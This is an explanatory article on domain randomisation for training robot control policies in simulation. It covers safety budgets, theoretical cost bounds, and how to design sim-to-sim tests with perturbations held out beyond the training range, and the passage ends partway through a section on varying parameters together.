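# Testing robot policies outside their training randomisation range, from one simulator to another

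## What is a randomisation range, and how can a robot end up outside it?

Domain randomisation is a method of training robot controllers in simulation. Engineers generate thousands of simulated worlds in which physical properties, such as the grip of the ground or the strength of the motors, vary at random within set limits. Those limits make up the randomisation range. Engineers hope that a controller that copes with all of these worlds will also cope with the real one. But real conditions may fall outside the range, and if the controller fails there, the robot could break its own legs or fall on someone.

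A four-legged robot might have to walk at whatever speed its operator sets. Many times a second, it measures its joint angles and body tilt and sends a command to the motor in each joint. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does.

Reinforcement learning finds the policy by trial and error. The robot acts, a reward function scores each step (for example, giving more points for matching the commanded speed), and the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) points out that random exploration can be dangerous on a physical robot, and that collecting enough samples can take thousands of hours. In a simulator, a program that computes how the robot moves under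 given forces, a fall does no damage and training can be fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safe transfer out of simulation, reports running 200 million training steps in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, which means that the simulated robot and the real one behave differently under the same actions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) splits this gap into two quantities. The first is how far the simulator's prediction of the next moment is from what really happens, over the situations the real robot meets. The second is the difference between a particular policy's expected total reward in simulation and on the robot. This second gap is large when a policy scores very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the physics. But a policy that tolerates the differences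 can transfer well even though the simulator is wrong, and domain randomisation aims to produce such policies.

### Where the idea came from

Later papers generally trace the method to Tobin and colleagues, who randomised the simulated images but not the physics. They trained a neural network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated images with random colours, textures, lights and camera positions. They hypothesised that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might be "just another variation" to the network. The network located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 cm on average, but its error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

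Randomised physics is a little older. Tobin and colleagues credit Igor Mordatch and collaborators with improving transfer to a real robot by training a policy on a collection of slightly different dynamics models. They also describe another group's gripper that learned to pivot a tool under random friction and random delays. By the end of 2017, an object-pushing policy trained with randomised dynamics had also been transferred to a real robotic arm with no training on the arm itself. Roboticists call this zero-shot transfer, which means running a policy in the target environment, where people use or test it, without any further training there.

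### The range as a box

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. Researchers choose which simulator parameters to vary and give each one a lower and an upper bound. At the start of every episode (one run of the task from start to finish), the training program draws a value for each parameter uniformly between its bounds, builds an environment with those values, and trains the policy in it.

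In symbols, the parameter vector ξ holds one number per varied property. The allowed set Ξ contains every permitted ξ, and since each parameter has its own interval, Ξ is a box with one side per parameter. A sampling distribution μ gives the probability of drawing each point of the box. Write J(π, ξ) for the total reward that policy π can expect in the environment ξ, with later steps counting slightly less than earlier ones. Training then looks for the π that maximises

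E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from μ,

which is the average reward over the box. The nominal environment is the one with every parameter at its default.

The people who train a policy choose its randomisation range, so ranges can differ between projects. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), on gaits driven by a rhythm-producing circuit (a central pattern generator), draws the ground's friction coefficient from 0.40 to 1.25 and multiplies motor strength by a factor from 0.90 to 1.10. A coefficient of 0.40 means that a foot slips once the sideways force on it exceeds 40 per cent of the force pressing it down. *SLR* (2024), on another quadruped controller, uses friction from 0.2 to 2.75 and motor strength from 0.8 to 1.2. A floor with a coefficient of 0.3 is therefore outside the first project's range but inside the second's, and so is a motor delivering 85 per cent of its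 rated torque.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers normally calibrate the simulator against the physical system first, then randomise its parameters over a range meant to include the real robot's values. That range can have the wrong centre or the wrong width. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) gives an example in which the estimated mass is 1 and the range extends 50 per cent either side, so training draws masses between 0.5 and 1.5. If the true mass is 2, training never samples it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a narrow distribution can miss the conditions of deployment, while an overly broad one wastes the policy's capacity. According to Mehta and colleagues, people tend to adjust the ranges by trial and error when transfer fails.

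A policy may also get little practice in some parts of the randomisation range. If friction and motor strength vary independently and uniformly, both fall in their lowest tenth in one episode out of a hundred. If payload varies the same way, only one episode in a thousand also has a payload in its heaviest tenth. Training can still include these rare combinations. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim of the method as having the real world fall within the training support, which is the set of environments that the sampling can produce.

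### Reward, cost and budget

Average reward does not measure safety separately. One could subtract points for dangerous movements, but a policy could still make them whenever the extra speed earned more reward than the penalty removed. The constrained Markov decision process, the formal framework that As and colleagues use, measures safety separately from reward. It consists of the possible states of the robot and its surroundings, the available actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor, a reward, and a cost that counts unsafe events over an episode. Training has to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a budget d.

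For a real quadruped, the Unitree Go1, As and colleagues set the cost at each time step to 1 if any joint angle has passed 75 per cent of its limit in either direction, and to 0 otherwise. The threshold is below the limit because excessive joint motion can make the legs hit each other before any joint reaches its hard stop, and such a collision can cause a fall or serious damage. They chose this cost partly because the real robot measures joint positions reliably, so they could count violations on the hardware in the same way as in simulation.

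With domain randomisation, the problem is to maximise the average of J(π, ξ) over the box while keeping the average of C(π, ξ) over the box at most d, where C(π, ξ) is the expected total cost in environment ξ. The constraint does not depend on the target environment, so a policy can satisfy it in training and break it elsewhere.

In a made-up example without discounting, the budget is 25, meaning that a joint may spend an average of 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode in its forbidden margin. A policy averages 20 steps across the training environments. On a slippery floor, the robot's feet slide, its legs swing wide to recover, and the average rises to 60. The cost underestimation, the amount by which cost in the target exceeds average cost in the training simulations, is 40, and the budget overrun is 35. Cost can also be underestimated without a budget overrun. If a policy averages 5 steps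 in training and 20 on the slippery floor, the underestimation is 15, but the policy is still within budget.

### Three ways to be outside

A robot can end up outside the range when a parameter that training varied takes a value beyond its bounds, as when a robot trained on friction down to 0.40 walks onto wet tiles at 0.3. It can also start inside the range and drift out, since, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, parts wear and motors and batteries change with temperature. Even a value slightly past a bound can change the nature of a task. Mehta and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a puck under a restricted set of frictions and dampings, most of which made the puck stop when the arm stopped pushing. At the lower values they held back for testing, the puck kept sliding after contact. In another held-out environment, the joint motors were so weak that the arm could not lift itself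 after gravity had pulled it down.

A robot can also leave the range through a parameter that nobody varied. Designers randomise some simulator settings and leave the rest at their defaults. A fixed setting has a range of zero width, so any change to it puts the robot outside. *SLR* varies the mass of the robot's individual links by 20 per cent either way, while *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* lists mass added to the body among its randomised quantities, but not link mass. A robot trained on the second list would leave its range if it were fitted with heavier lower legs, even with an ordinary floor and motors. Several simulated tests by As and colleagues work this way. In one, they trained a quadruped at a single friction value while varying some of its actuator settings, then tested it on more slippery ground.

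In both of those situations, the simulator has a parameter for the thing that changed, and someone could have varied it during training. A structural mismatch is a difference that no setting of the training simulator's parameters can reproduce. For example, Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators rarely model batteries. When a robot accelerates hard, its battery's voltage drops and reduces the available torque, by an amount that depends on the battery's temperature, age and recent use. Randomising motor strength reproduces this poorly, because the strength factor usually stays the same for a whole episode, while a real motor can be strong as the robot walks and then weaken when it jumps.

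Their catalogue lists many more such effects. Gears have backlash, a little free play before the teeth engage. Links that engineers model as rigid bend and vibrate under load. A real foot deforms as it lands and may stick, slip and lift off within one step, while simulators commonly use point contacts and simplified friction to stay fast. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned environment models, argues more generally that randomisation varies parameters inside a fixed physics engine whose own assumptions may be false. *Physical AI* adds that neither narrow nor broad distributions cover unmodelled contact.

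*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* says that unmodelled friction, backlash, latency and contact are the dominant error in real transfer, and that no fitting of masses and lengths can remove it. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a limitation of its own experiment and does not measure it. The number of these structural errors doesn't show how much of the sim-to-real gap they cause either, since many small ones may do less harm than one badly wrong friction coefficient.

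Whether a difference counts as an out-of-bounds parameter or a structural mismatch also depends on the simulator. *SLR* randomises a system delay of up to three time steps, so a longer delay is an out-of-bounds parameter. In a simulator with no delay setting, the same delay would be a structural mismatch. Better simulators represent more of the missing physics as adjustable parameters, and someone then has to choose a range for each one.

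### Rehearsing the departure in a second simulator

These causes are hard to tell apart on a real robot. If a quadruped stumbles on a wet floor, the friction may have been below its training range, its battery voltage may have dropped at that moment, or both may have happened. A sim-to-sim test removes this ambiguity because the experimenter trains the policy in one simulated setting, tests it in another that stands in for reality, and chooses exactly what differs between them. A change that appears only in the test is called a held-out perturbation.

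The stand-in for reality can be another simulator. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, trained controllers inside a neural network's imitation of a video game and treated the game as "reality", because they had built the imitation without using any knowledge of the game's inner workings. As and colleagues created a structural mismatch between two models of a simulated race car. The training model left out the forces between tyre and road, and no setting of its parameters could have supplied them. The test model included those forces, along with detailed motor dynamics.

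Such tests are inexpensive, and a fall harms nobody. They are also repeatable, which Aljalbout and colleagues consider impossible with physical robots because real-world conditions are never exactly the same twice. An experimenter can run two policies from the same starting position on the same floor, then change only the friction and run them again.

The larger advantage is that the experimenter knows the target's true parameters. They can say whether the target was outside the range, in which parameter and by how far, and can compute the cost there as exactly as computing time allows. They can also train a separate policy directly in the target environment to learn how well any policy could have done. As and colleagues use such a benchmark to judge how much reward their safer policies give up.

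But a sim-to-sim test includes only the differences from training conditions that someone built into it. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, the simulator standing in for reality uses the same equations as the model fitted to it, so randomisation has no structural mismatch to compensate for. The results favour measuring the robot's parameters before widening the range around them, but the paper warns against treating this as evidence about robots whose physics the simulator gets wrong.

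## Why can a policy that is safe in training be unsafe just outside the range?

A policy can stay within its safety budget throughout training and exceed it in the target environment for two main reasons. The budget limits the average cost across the training environments, so the cost in some of them can be above the budget. Training also favours policies that use the whole budget, so even a small rise in cost can put them over it.

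### Averages and used-up budgets

Suppose a quadruped trains on ten equally likely floors and may spend an average of 25 steps per episode with a joint in its forbidden margin. If it spends 20 steps there on nine of the floors and 70 on the slipperiest, the average is 25 and the policy satisfies the constraint. But it is already unsafe on a floor inside its randomisation range, and it will probably do no better on a slightly slipperier one. In the extreme case, the policy could satisfy the constraint by spending no steps in the margin on nine floors and 250 on the tenth.

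This would matter less if policies stayed well below their budgets, but they usually have no reason to. Walking faster earns more reward but also swings the joints further. The training algorithm can therefore keep gaining reward by speeding the robot up until the average cost reaches the budget of 25. The constraint is then binding, meaning that a larger budget would allow more reward. If the robot's fastest possible gait costs only 10, the constraint isn't binding, and the policy has 15 steps to spare.

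Training can also draw a policy towards the simulator's mistakes. Researchers have pointed out that a policy may often visit situations that the simulation penalises too little. For example, if simulated feet grip too well in sharp turns, those turns carry too small a penalty, and a policy that maximises reward will make more of them.

### An example with three states

In a small decision problem constructed by As and colleagues, all the simulated environments are identical, so averaging plays no part. The agent starts in state 0 and chooses action 1 or action 2. It then moves to state 1 or state 2 and stays there forever. Every step in state 1 brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other states bring neither, so the agent can earn reward only by incurring cost.

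In simulation, action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.5 + ε, and action 2 does so with probability 0.5. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. Let ε be 0.05 and the discount factor 0.99, so that each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. Staying in state 1 from the second step onwards then has a total cost of 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99. The expected cost of each action is 99 times its probability of leading to state 1.

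| Choice | Cost in every simulation | Cost in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.55 × 99 = 54.45 | 0.60 × 99 = 59.40 |
| Action 2 | 0.50 × 99 = 49.50 | 0.55 × 99 = 54.45 |

Action 1 costs 54.45 in simulation, exactly the budget, and earns more reward than action 2, so domain randomisation selects it. In reality it costs 59.4, so the simulation underestimates the cost by 4.95 and the policy exceeds the budget by the same amount. Always taking action 2 is the only policy that is safe in reality, but training never selects it because it earns less reward in simulation.

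The proof holds for any ε above 0 and up to 0.25, so the policy will be unsafe however close the simulations are to reality. But the amount by which it exceeds the budget shrinks with ε. At ε = 0.001, it exceeds a budget of about 50 by about 0.1, which would matter little unless the budget was a strict limit.

The example also depends on a tight budget. If the budget were 60, action 1 would be safe in reality too. If it were 57, the policy would be 2.55 under budget in simulation but 2.4 over in reality. A policy is safe in reality only if its spare budget in training is at least as large as the amount by which training underestimates its cost.

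A safety margin can keep the policy within the real budget. If engineers train with a budget of 49.5, which is 4.95 below the real one, the policy can't take action 1 even occasionally without exceeding the training budget. It always takes action 2, and its cost in reality is 54.45, exactly the real budget. Its reward in reality is about 8 per cent lower than with action 1. A margin about half that size isn't enough, because with a training budget of 52 the policy would choose each action about half the time and its cost in reality would be 56.95. The right margin is easy to set here because the size of the mismatch is known, which is rarely true for a real robot.

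### How much can training underestimate cost?

As and colleagues prove an upper limit on the real cost of any policy π, which they call Lemma 4.1. In slightly simplified notation, it is

C\*(π) ≤ E[C(π, ξ)] + (γL / (1 − γ)) × E[W].

C\*(π) is the expected total cost in the target environment. E[C(π, ξ)], which the budget limits, is the average cost over the training environments. The rest of the right-hand side therefore bounds how much the training average can underestimate the target cost.

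W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's probability distribution over next states and the target's, given the same state and action. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand spread over the possible next states, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. In the three-state example, 5 per cent of the sand has to move one unit, from state 2 to state 1, so W is 0.05.

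E[W] is the average of this distance over the training environments and the situations the policy meets in them, with earlier steps counting more. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that future cost in the target can change per unit of distance between two states. It is large if a small difference in position can separate a safe robot from one about to fall. The factor γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, turns an average error per step into a total over the episode, and equals 99 when γ = 0.99.

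In the three-state example, an agent in state 1 faces a future cost of 100 and an agent in state 2 faces none, so L is 100. The mismatch exists only in the starting state, which accounts for 1 per cent of the discounted time. E[W] is therefore 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and the correction is 99 × 100 × 0.0005 = 4.95. Adding this to the simulated cost of 54.45 gives 59.4, which is exactly the real cost.

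The proof compares the simulator's next state with the target's at each step. A mismatch of W changes the expected future cost by at most L × W, and adding up these changes over the episode gives the bound. The same argument limits how far the real cost can fall below the simulated cost, so a mismatch can also make a policy safer than it looked in training.

The lemma's ceiling rises with the average distance between the target and the training environments, whether the target is inside or outside the randomisation range. A target just outside a narrow range can therefore have a lower ceiling than one in the corner of a very wide range.

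### Why the bound may be loose

The bound was exact in the example because every term in it was known. If an engineer knew only that W never exceeded 0.05 in any state, they would have to use 0.05 in place of 0.0005, and the correction would grow from 4.95 to 495. The bound on real cost would then be 549.45, although no policy in this problem can have a cost above 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, find a similar weakness in an older bound on how much a policy's value can differ between two models. The older proof adds up the probability that the model misplaces at each step, and the total can exceed 1. They instead track how much the two models' predictions still overlap, and prove that no tighter bound is possible from the same information. If a model misplaces up to 5 per cent of the probability at each step and γ is 0.99, the older bound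 is 495 and theirs is 83.2. Their measure of mismatch ignores how far apart the states are, so their bound can't simply replace Lemma 4.1.

Even 83.2 is most of the possible 100, and a real error could be that large. A robot might never fall in simulation, but in reality have a 5 per cent chance of falling at each step and be unable to get up again. If every step on the ground costs 1, its simulated cost is 0 and its real cost is 83.2. Any bound that covers the worst arrangement of errors this small must therefore be at least 83.2.

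Most errors probably aren't arranged so badly. The Wasserstein distance counts a harmless error as much as a harmful one of the same size, and L is set by the most sensitive place in the state space, even if the robot rarely goes there. For both reasons, the bound can be far above the real cost.

As and colleagues acknowledge that L and W are unknown in advance and that estimating them takes data from the real system. Their training method therefore replaces the unknown term with a penalty estimated from simulations alone. The lemma helps explain why costs are underestimated, but engineers can't calculate it for a robot they have never run.

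### Theory for targets inside the range

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* gives more optimistic results, but it assumes that the real environment is in the simulator's set and that training finds the policy with the best average reward. It measures how much reward this policy loses compared with the best possible policy for the real environment, and has no safety budget. Under these assumptions, the loss for a finite set of environments grows roughly with the square root of the episode's length, so the loss per step shrinks in longer episodes. The policy needs memory for this because it has to work out from recent experience which environment it is in.

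A simplified version of the proof shows why the target has to be in the set. Suppose there are ten equally likely training environments, and a policy's loss in each is how many points it falls short of the best possible policy there. If some policy loses at most 5 points in every environment, then the policy with the lowest average loss must lose at most 5 points on average, or 50 in total. Losses can't be negative, so it loses at most 50 in any single environment. That limit applies to the real environment if it is one of the ten. An eleventh environment isn't included in the average, so the policy could lose any amount there.

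When a parameter such as friction varies continuously, the bound is divided by the probability of sampling a training environment close to the real one. If the real environment is well outside the training range, that probability is zero and the bound is infinite.

The theory also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited expected number of steps. A mechanical arm, the paper's example, meets this condition because it can always return to an earlier position. Without the condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode, which is the worst possible rate. A quadruped with a broken leg can't return to walking, so the theory doesn't cover some of the accidents that a safety budget is meant to prevent.

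Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, notes that generalisation is futile if test data can be arbitrary or unrelated to the training data. Anyone who drops the assumption that the target is in the training range must therefore replace it with another, such as a limit on how far outside the range it is.

Most of the newer theory assumes that the target system lies inside the randomisation range. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus noise. The cost penalises deviations and control effort; it does not count unsafe events. They estimate the system from N experiments and randomise over a region around the estimate, which contains the true system with high probability and shrinks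 as N grows. The excess cost then falls in proportion to 1/N, the best rate any method can achieve.

This result concerns a small range centred on measurements. One of the supporting proofs requires the range to be at most 1/256 across, in the units of the system's parameters, and much smaller for systems that are costly to control. According to the paper, how much discrepancy a policy can tolerate is poorly understood.

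Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, also start from real data. They fit a distribution of simulator parameters to recordings of the real system and prove that, under certain conditions, it converges on the true parameters as the recordings accumulate. This could correct a range with the wrong centre, provided the search covers the true values. But the proof assumes that some setting of the simulator reproduces reality exactly, and no setting does when there is a structural mismatch.

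*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) presents an algorithm that improves a controller in small steps while keeping every sampled system stable, meaning that disturbances die away. The algorithm has to start from a controller that already stabilises all the sampled systems. The guarantee covers only those systems, so it doesn't extend to the rest of the range or to systems outside it. The proof relies on the fact that a small enough change to a stable system leaves it stable. This implies that the controller will also work slightly beyond the sampled systems, but it doesn't show how far.

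### When policies can extrapolate

The reason to expect policies to work outside their range is that physics usually changes gradually. A floor with a friction coefficient of 0.39 is very similar to one with 0.40, so a policy that walks well on the second should also walk well on the first.

In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a slight change in the dynamics and rewards changes a policy's expected total reward only slightly. They then train at a single parameter setting and use the rates at which the dynamics and rewards change with the parameters to generate approximate data for nearby settings. The bound on the error in the values estimated this way grows with the square of the distance from the training setting, so halving the distance cuts the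 bound to about a quarter. They report that the method generalises about as well as domain randomisation in simulated tasks.

The smoothness conditions are restrictive, though. The discount factor must be less than 1 / (K(1 + P)), where K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states, and P is how sharply the policy's action changes with the state. At a discount factor of 0.99, K(1 + P) must be below about 1.01. If K is 1, the policy can barely react to what the robot senses. If small uncorrected leans grow by more than about 1 per cent per step, no policy meets the condition.

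A policy can fail the condition and still extrapolate. In a made-up example, each step multiplies a robot's lean by a number a, the policy subtracts 0.9 times the current lean, and random knocks with a variance of 1 disturb the result. The robot stays up as long as a − 0.9 is between −1 and 1. If training covers values of a from 1 to 1.8, the policy is stable throughout that range and beyond it, up to 1.9. But the theorem would apply only with a discount factor below about 0.3, because it allows for the policy's reactions to drive nearby states apart and ignores feedback that brings them back together.

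In the same example, safety can disappear quickly outside the training range. The cost is the long-run average of the squared lean, which equals 1 / (1 − (a − 0.9)²). Averaged over the training range, it is 1.7. At the edge of the range, where a is 1.8, it is 5.3. It reaches 10.3 at 1.85 and 50.3 at 1.89, and at 1.9 it grows without limit. The policy does extrapolate, and the cost rises smoothly past the edge of the range. But the policy would have met a budget of 2 in training, and a short way outside the range its cost is several times that.

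Whether a safety margin can cover a small step outside the range therefore depends on how steeply cost rises there. Cost may rise gently if a floor becomes slightly more slippery but the robot's feet still grip. It can rise abruptly where the task itself changes. For example, if a motor has only just enough torque to raise an arm, losing another 1 per cent of its torque can leave the arm on the table for the rest of the episode.

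## How is a test with held-out perturbations designed?

Theory gives only loose limits on how steeply a policy's cost rises outside its training range, so experimenters have to measure it. They take a trained policy, change something in the simulator and count the unsafe steps. They first decide what to change and by how much, whether to change several things at once, and whether to make the change before an episode starts or partway through.

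### What to hold out

The mildest held-out perturbation is a value between trained ones. A quadruped could train on floors with friction from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.9 to 1.25, and the test could use a floor at 0.8. Researchers call this interpolation, because training covered values on both sides. A floor at 0.3 requires extrapolation, because it is more slippery than any floor in training. Success at 0.8 is weak evidence about 0.3, where the feet may slide in ways they never did in training.

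An experimenter can also hold out a combination of conditions that appear separately in training but never together. For example, the robot might train on slippery floors with light loads and on dry floors with heavy loads, then be tested carrying a heavy load across a slippery floor.

A harder test changes a parameter that was kept fixed during training. The benchmarks for this grew out of work on robust training. *EPOpt* (2016) was an early method for learning robust policies from an ensemble of simulated models. In 2020, Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described the Real-World RL Suite, which adds safety constraints and changed conditions to an existing set of simulated control tasks. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) used five of the suite's tasks, which involve three simulated robots, and changed one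 physical parameter for each robot in testing.

They also trained two sets of policies with domain randomisation for comparison, one varying the parameter that the test would change and the other varying a different parameter.

| Robot | Test range | Training range, same parameter | Training range, different parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | Pole length 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.875 to 1.125 | Pole mass 0.05 to 0.15 |
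| Two-legged walker | Torso length 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 | Ground friction 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Quadruped | Torso density 500 to 1,500 | 750 to 1,250 | Ground friction 1.00 to 2.00 |

The training that Queeney and Benosman call "in-distribution" varies the same parameter as the test, but covers only the middle half of each test range. A quadruped with a torso density of 600, for example, is outside the training range. The policies therefore had to extrapolate in about half of the test environments, and an average over the whole range mixes those cases with the easier ones. For policies trained on a different parameter, only the nominal environment appeared in both training and testing.

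The most demanding choice is to hold out part of the physics. For example, As and colleagues left tyre forces out of their race car's training simulator, which uses a semi-kinematic bicycle model that treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. They tested the policy on a dynamic model from an autonomous racing project, in which the tyres have to generate the forces that turn the car. A policy that has learned to turn sharply at speed may therefore run wide. This can raise the safety cost, which is 1 per step for leaving the arena and equals the car's kinetic energy for hitting an obstacle, so a crash at twice the speed has four times the cost.

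Replacing a simulator changes many things at once, and some of them may have nothing to do with the physics being tested. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, therefore tested in stages. They trained walking policies for TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid weighing about 100 kg, in the Isaac Gym simulator. They first ran the policies in a second simulator, MuJoCo, with every parameter at its nominal value, to see how well they performed when only the simulator changed.

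Then they set joint damping and friction to the limits of the ranges used in domain randomisation. Finally, they added a spring to every joint, with a stiffness of 250 newton metres per radian, that pulled the joint back towards its starting angle. At about 6 degrees from that angle, the spring would exert a torque of roughly 25 newton metres. Joint damping cannot imitate this, because damping acts only on a moving joint. If a policy walks well in the first two stages and falls in the third, the springs are the likely cause.

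The connection between policy and simulator can also introduce a difference. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) compared two ways of running the same simulator, Gazebo. When the policy and simulator ran in a single program, each command took effect at the next physics update in all 100 trials. When they exchanged messages through ROS 2, a widely used robotics software system, the delay varied from one command to the next. Training with the direct connection and testing through ROS 2 therefore adds a random delay to every test, including the supposedly nominal one.

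### Comparing the training and test ranges

Identifying what a test holds out requires comparing its ranges with the training ranges, one parameter at a time. As and colleagues publish both sets of ranges for PointGoal2, a task from OpenAI's Safety Gym collection. A small simulated robot has to reach a goal, and it incurs costs for entering hazard zones, colliding with vases or knocking them so they move too fast. In the table below, damping and mass are multiples of their default values, while the gear figures are amounts added to the default. The gear setting determines how much force a motor produces for a given command.

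| Parameter | Training | Test | Held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping of sliding motion | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | Yes |
| Damping of turning | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | Yes |
| Mass | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Gear, sliding | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 | No |
| Gear, turning | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 | No |

Only damping and mass take values that training never included. The gear settings also vary in the test, but each test range lies inside its training range and is a quarter as wide. If a policy exceeded its budget in this test, the gear settings alone would probably not be the cause, although they could worsen the effect of low damping.

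The test also changes each parameter in only one direction, with lower damping, stronger motors and a heavier robot. Less damping makes the robot coast further and more mass makes it harder to stop, so the test probably produces many overshoots into hazard zones, which makes it a sensible test of safety. But it includes no robots with stiff joints or weak motors, so a good result doesn't extend to them.

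As and colleagues say that fixing damping and mass in training represents both ignorance of the real values and errors in the simulator's physics. It represents errors in the physics less well than ignorance of the values, because damping and mass are both settings the simulator already has. Of the paper's six simulated tasks, only the race car has a structural mismatch.

The other four tasks come from the Real-World RL Suite. The cart-and-pole task holds out pole length, and the walker task holds out torso length. The humanoid task holds out ground friction and knee-motor strength. The quadruped task holds out torso density, ground friction and the strength of the motors that swing its legs sideways. Several other motor settings vary over the same range in training and testing, so they add variety to the test environments without going outside the training range.

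Two papers can use the same task and still run different tests. Queeney and Benosman change the quadruped's torso density by up to 500 in either direction, while As and colleagues change it by up to 300 and also lower the friction by up to 0.95. If As and colleagues use the default friction of 1.5 that Queeney and Benosman give for this robot, their slipperiest floor has a coefficient of 0.55. A policy's score on the quadruped task is therefore hard to interpret without the perturbation ranges.

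The same test can also be in-range for one policy and held-out for another. Haridevan and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) to balance an inverted pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with the mass, inertia and motor response times multiplied by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Over 1,000 randomised episodes, the randomised policy earned an average reward of about 643, compared with 440 for the fixed-parameter policy.

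The paper gives no separate range for these episodes, so the test values presumably came from the training range. The randomised policy had trained on such variation, but the fixed-parameter policy had not. The result is evidence that training with 10 per cent variation helps a policy handle 10 per cent variation, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle 20 per cent.

### How far to move it

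Test ranges are often given as percentages of the nominal value, which can be misleading. Queeney and Benosman change the pole's length by 25 per cent in either direction, the quadruped's density by 50 per cent and the walker's torso length by 67 per cent. The walker's test isn't necessarily the hardest, because a small change in one parameter can do more harm than a large change in another. The effect of a change can also depend on the parameter's starting value. Lowering friction from 0.4 to 0.2 halves the sideways force that a foot can withstand before it slips, while raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 may hardly matter.

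Deployment conditions are a better guide to choosing test values when someone can measure them. If the robot will cross wet tiles, the experimenter can measure their friction and include that value. If a customer may load the robot with up to 8 kg, the test should include loads up to 8 kg.

The task must also remain physically possible under the perturbation. No policy can walk on a floor with no friction, so failure there can't be used to judge the training method. Experimenters can check for this by training a policy directly in the target environment. If that policy also exceeds the budget, probably either the perturbation is too large or no policy could meet the budget in those conditions.

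A single test point can miss the place where a policy breaks down. In the earlier example of a leaning robot, the cost at 1.85 is about twice the cost at 1.8, the edge of the training range, and at 1.9 the robot falls over. Someone who tested only at 1.85 would miss the fall and might expect a similar rise in cost over the next step. Testing at several points, from the edge outward, would reveal the sudden increase. Queeney and Benosman plot cost against the changed parameter and draw the budget as a horizontal line, so a reader can see where each policy's cost crosses it.

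When many parameters vary, it is easy to overestimate how far outside the training range a test goes. Suppose that training varied ten parameters independently, and that the test widens each interval by 20 per cent, adding a tenth of its old width at each end. For a single parameter, the old interval fills 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the new one. For all ten, the old box fills

(1/1.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

of the new volume. If the test draws values uniformly, 84 per cent of its environments fall outside the training range.

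None of the test environments is far outside the training range, because no parameter can go past its training bound by more than a tenth of the width of its training range. Only one of the ten parameters is out of bounds in 32 per cent of the test environments, and only two are in another 29 per cent. If one of the parameters is friction, with a training range of 0.40 to 1.25, the test range starts at 0.315. The test would then leave out wet tiles with a friction of 0.3, even though most of its environments count as "unseen".

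Widening the ranges only slightly can leave most test episodes inside the training ranges. In one of their tests, Cha and colleagues expanded the training ranges by 10 per cent. The range of link mass multipliers, for example, went from 0.6–1.4 to 0.56–1.44. The ranges for joint damping, motor inertia, motor strength and delay grew by the same proportion. If these five were the only parameters, and each were drawn independently once per episode, 62 per cent of the test episodes would lie inside the training ranges.

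Friction may change that figure, but the paper gives conflicting ranges for it. The main text gives a test range of 0.7 to 1.3 times the nominal value and describes this as well outside the training bounds. However, the table of training parameters lists a wider range, 0.6 to 1.4. An appendix gives the test range as 0.4 to 1.85. Depending on which numbers are right, friction was either always inside its training range or often far outside it.

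Experimenters can keep easy episodes within the training range from masking failures outside it. They could set the distance directly by drawing only environments in which at least one parameter is outside its training range by a quarter of that range's width, then repeat the test at half the width. They could also draw from the wider ranges but report the in-range and out-of-range episodes separately.

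### One parameter at a time, or several together

Changing one parameter at a time makes a failure easy to explain and requires far fewer test environments than testing every combination. With five parameters and ten values of each, it takes 50 environments instead of 100,000.

A test that changes one parameter at a time can't detect failures caused by interactions between parameters. Suppose a quadruped is allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode. It averages 20 on a slippery floor and 20 with a heavy load, so it passes both tests. When it carries the heavy load on the slippery floor, its legs slide further and each slide takes longer to correct, so it averages 60.

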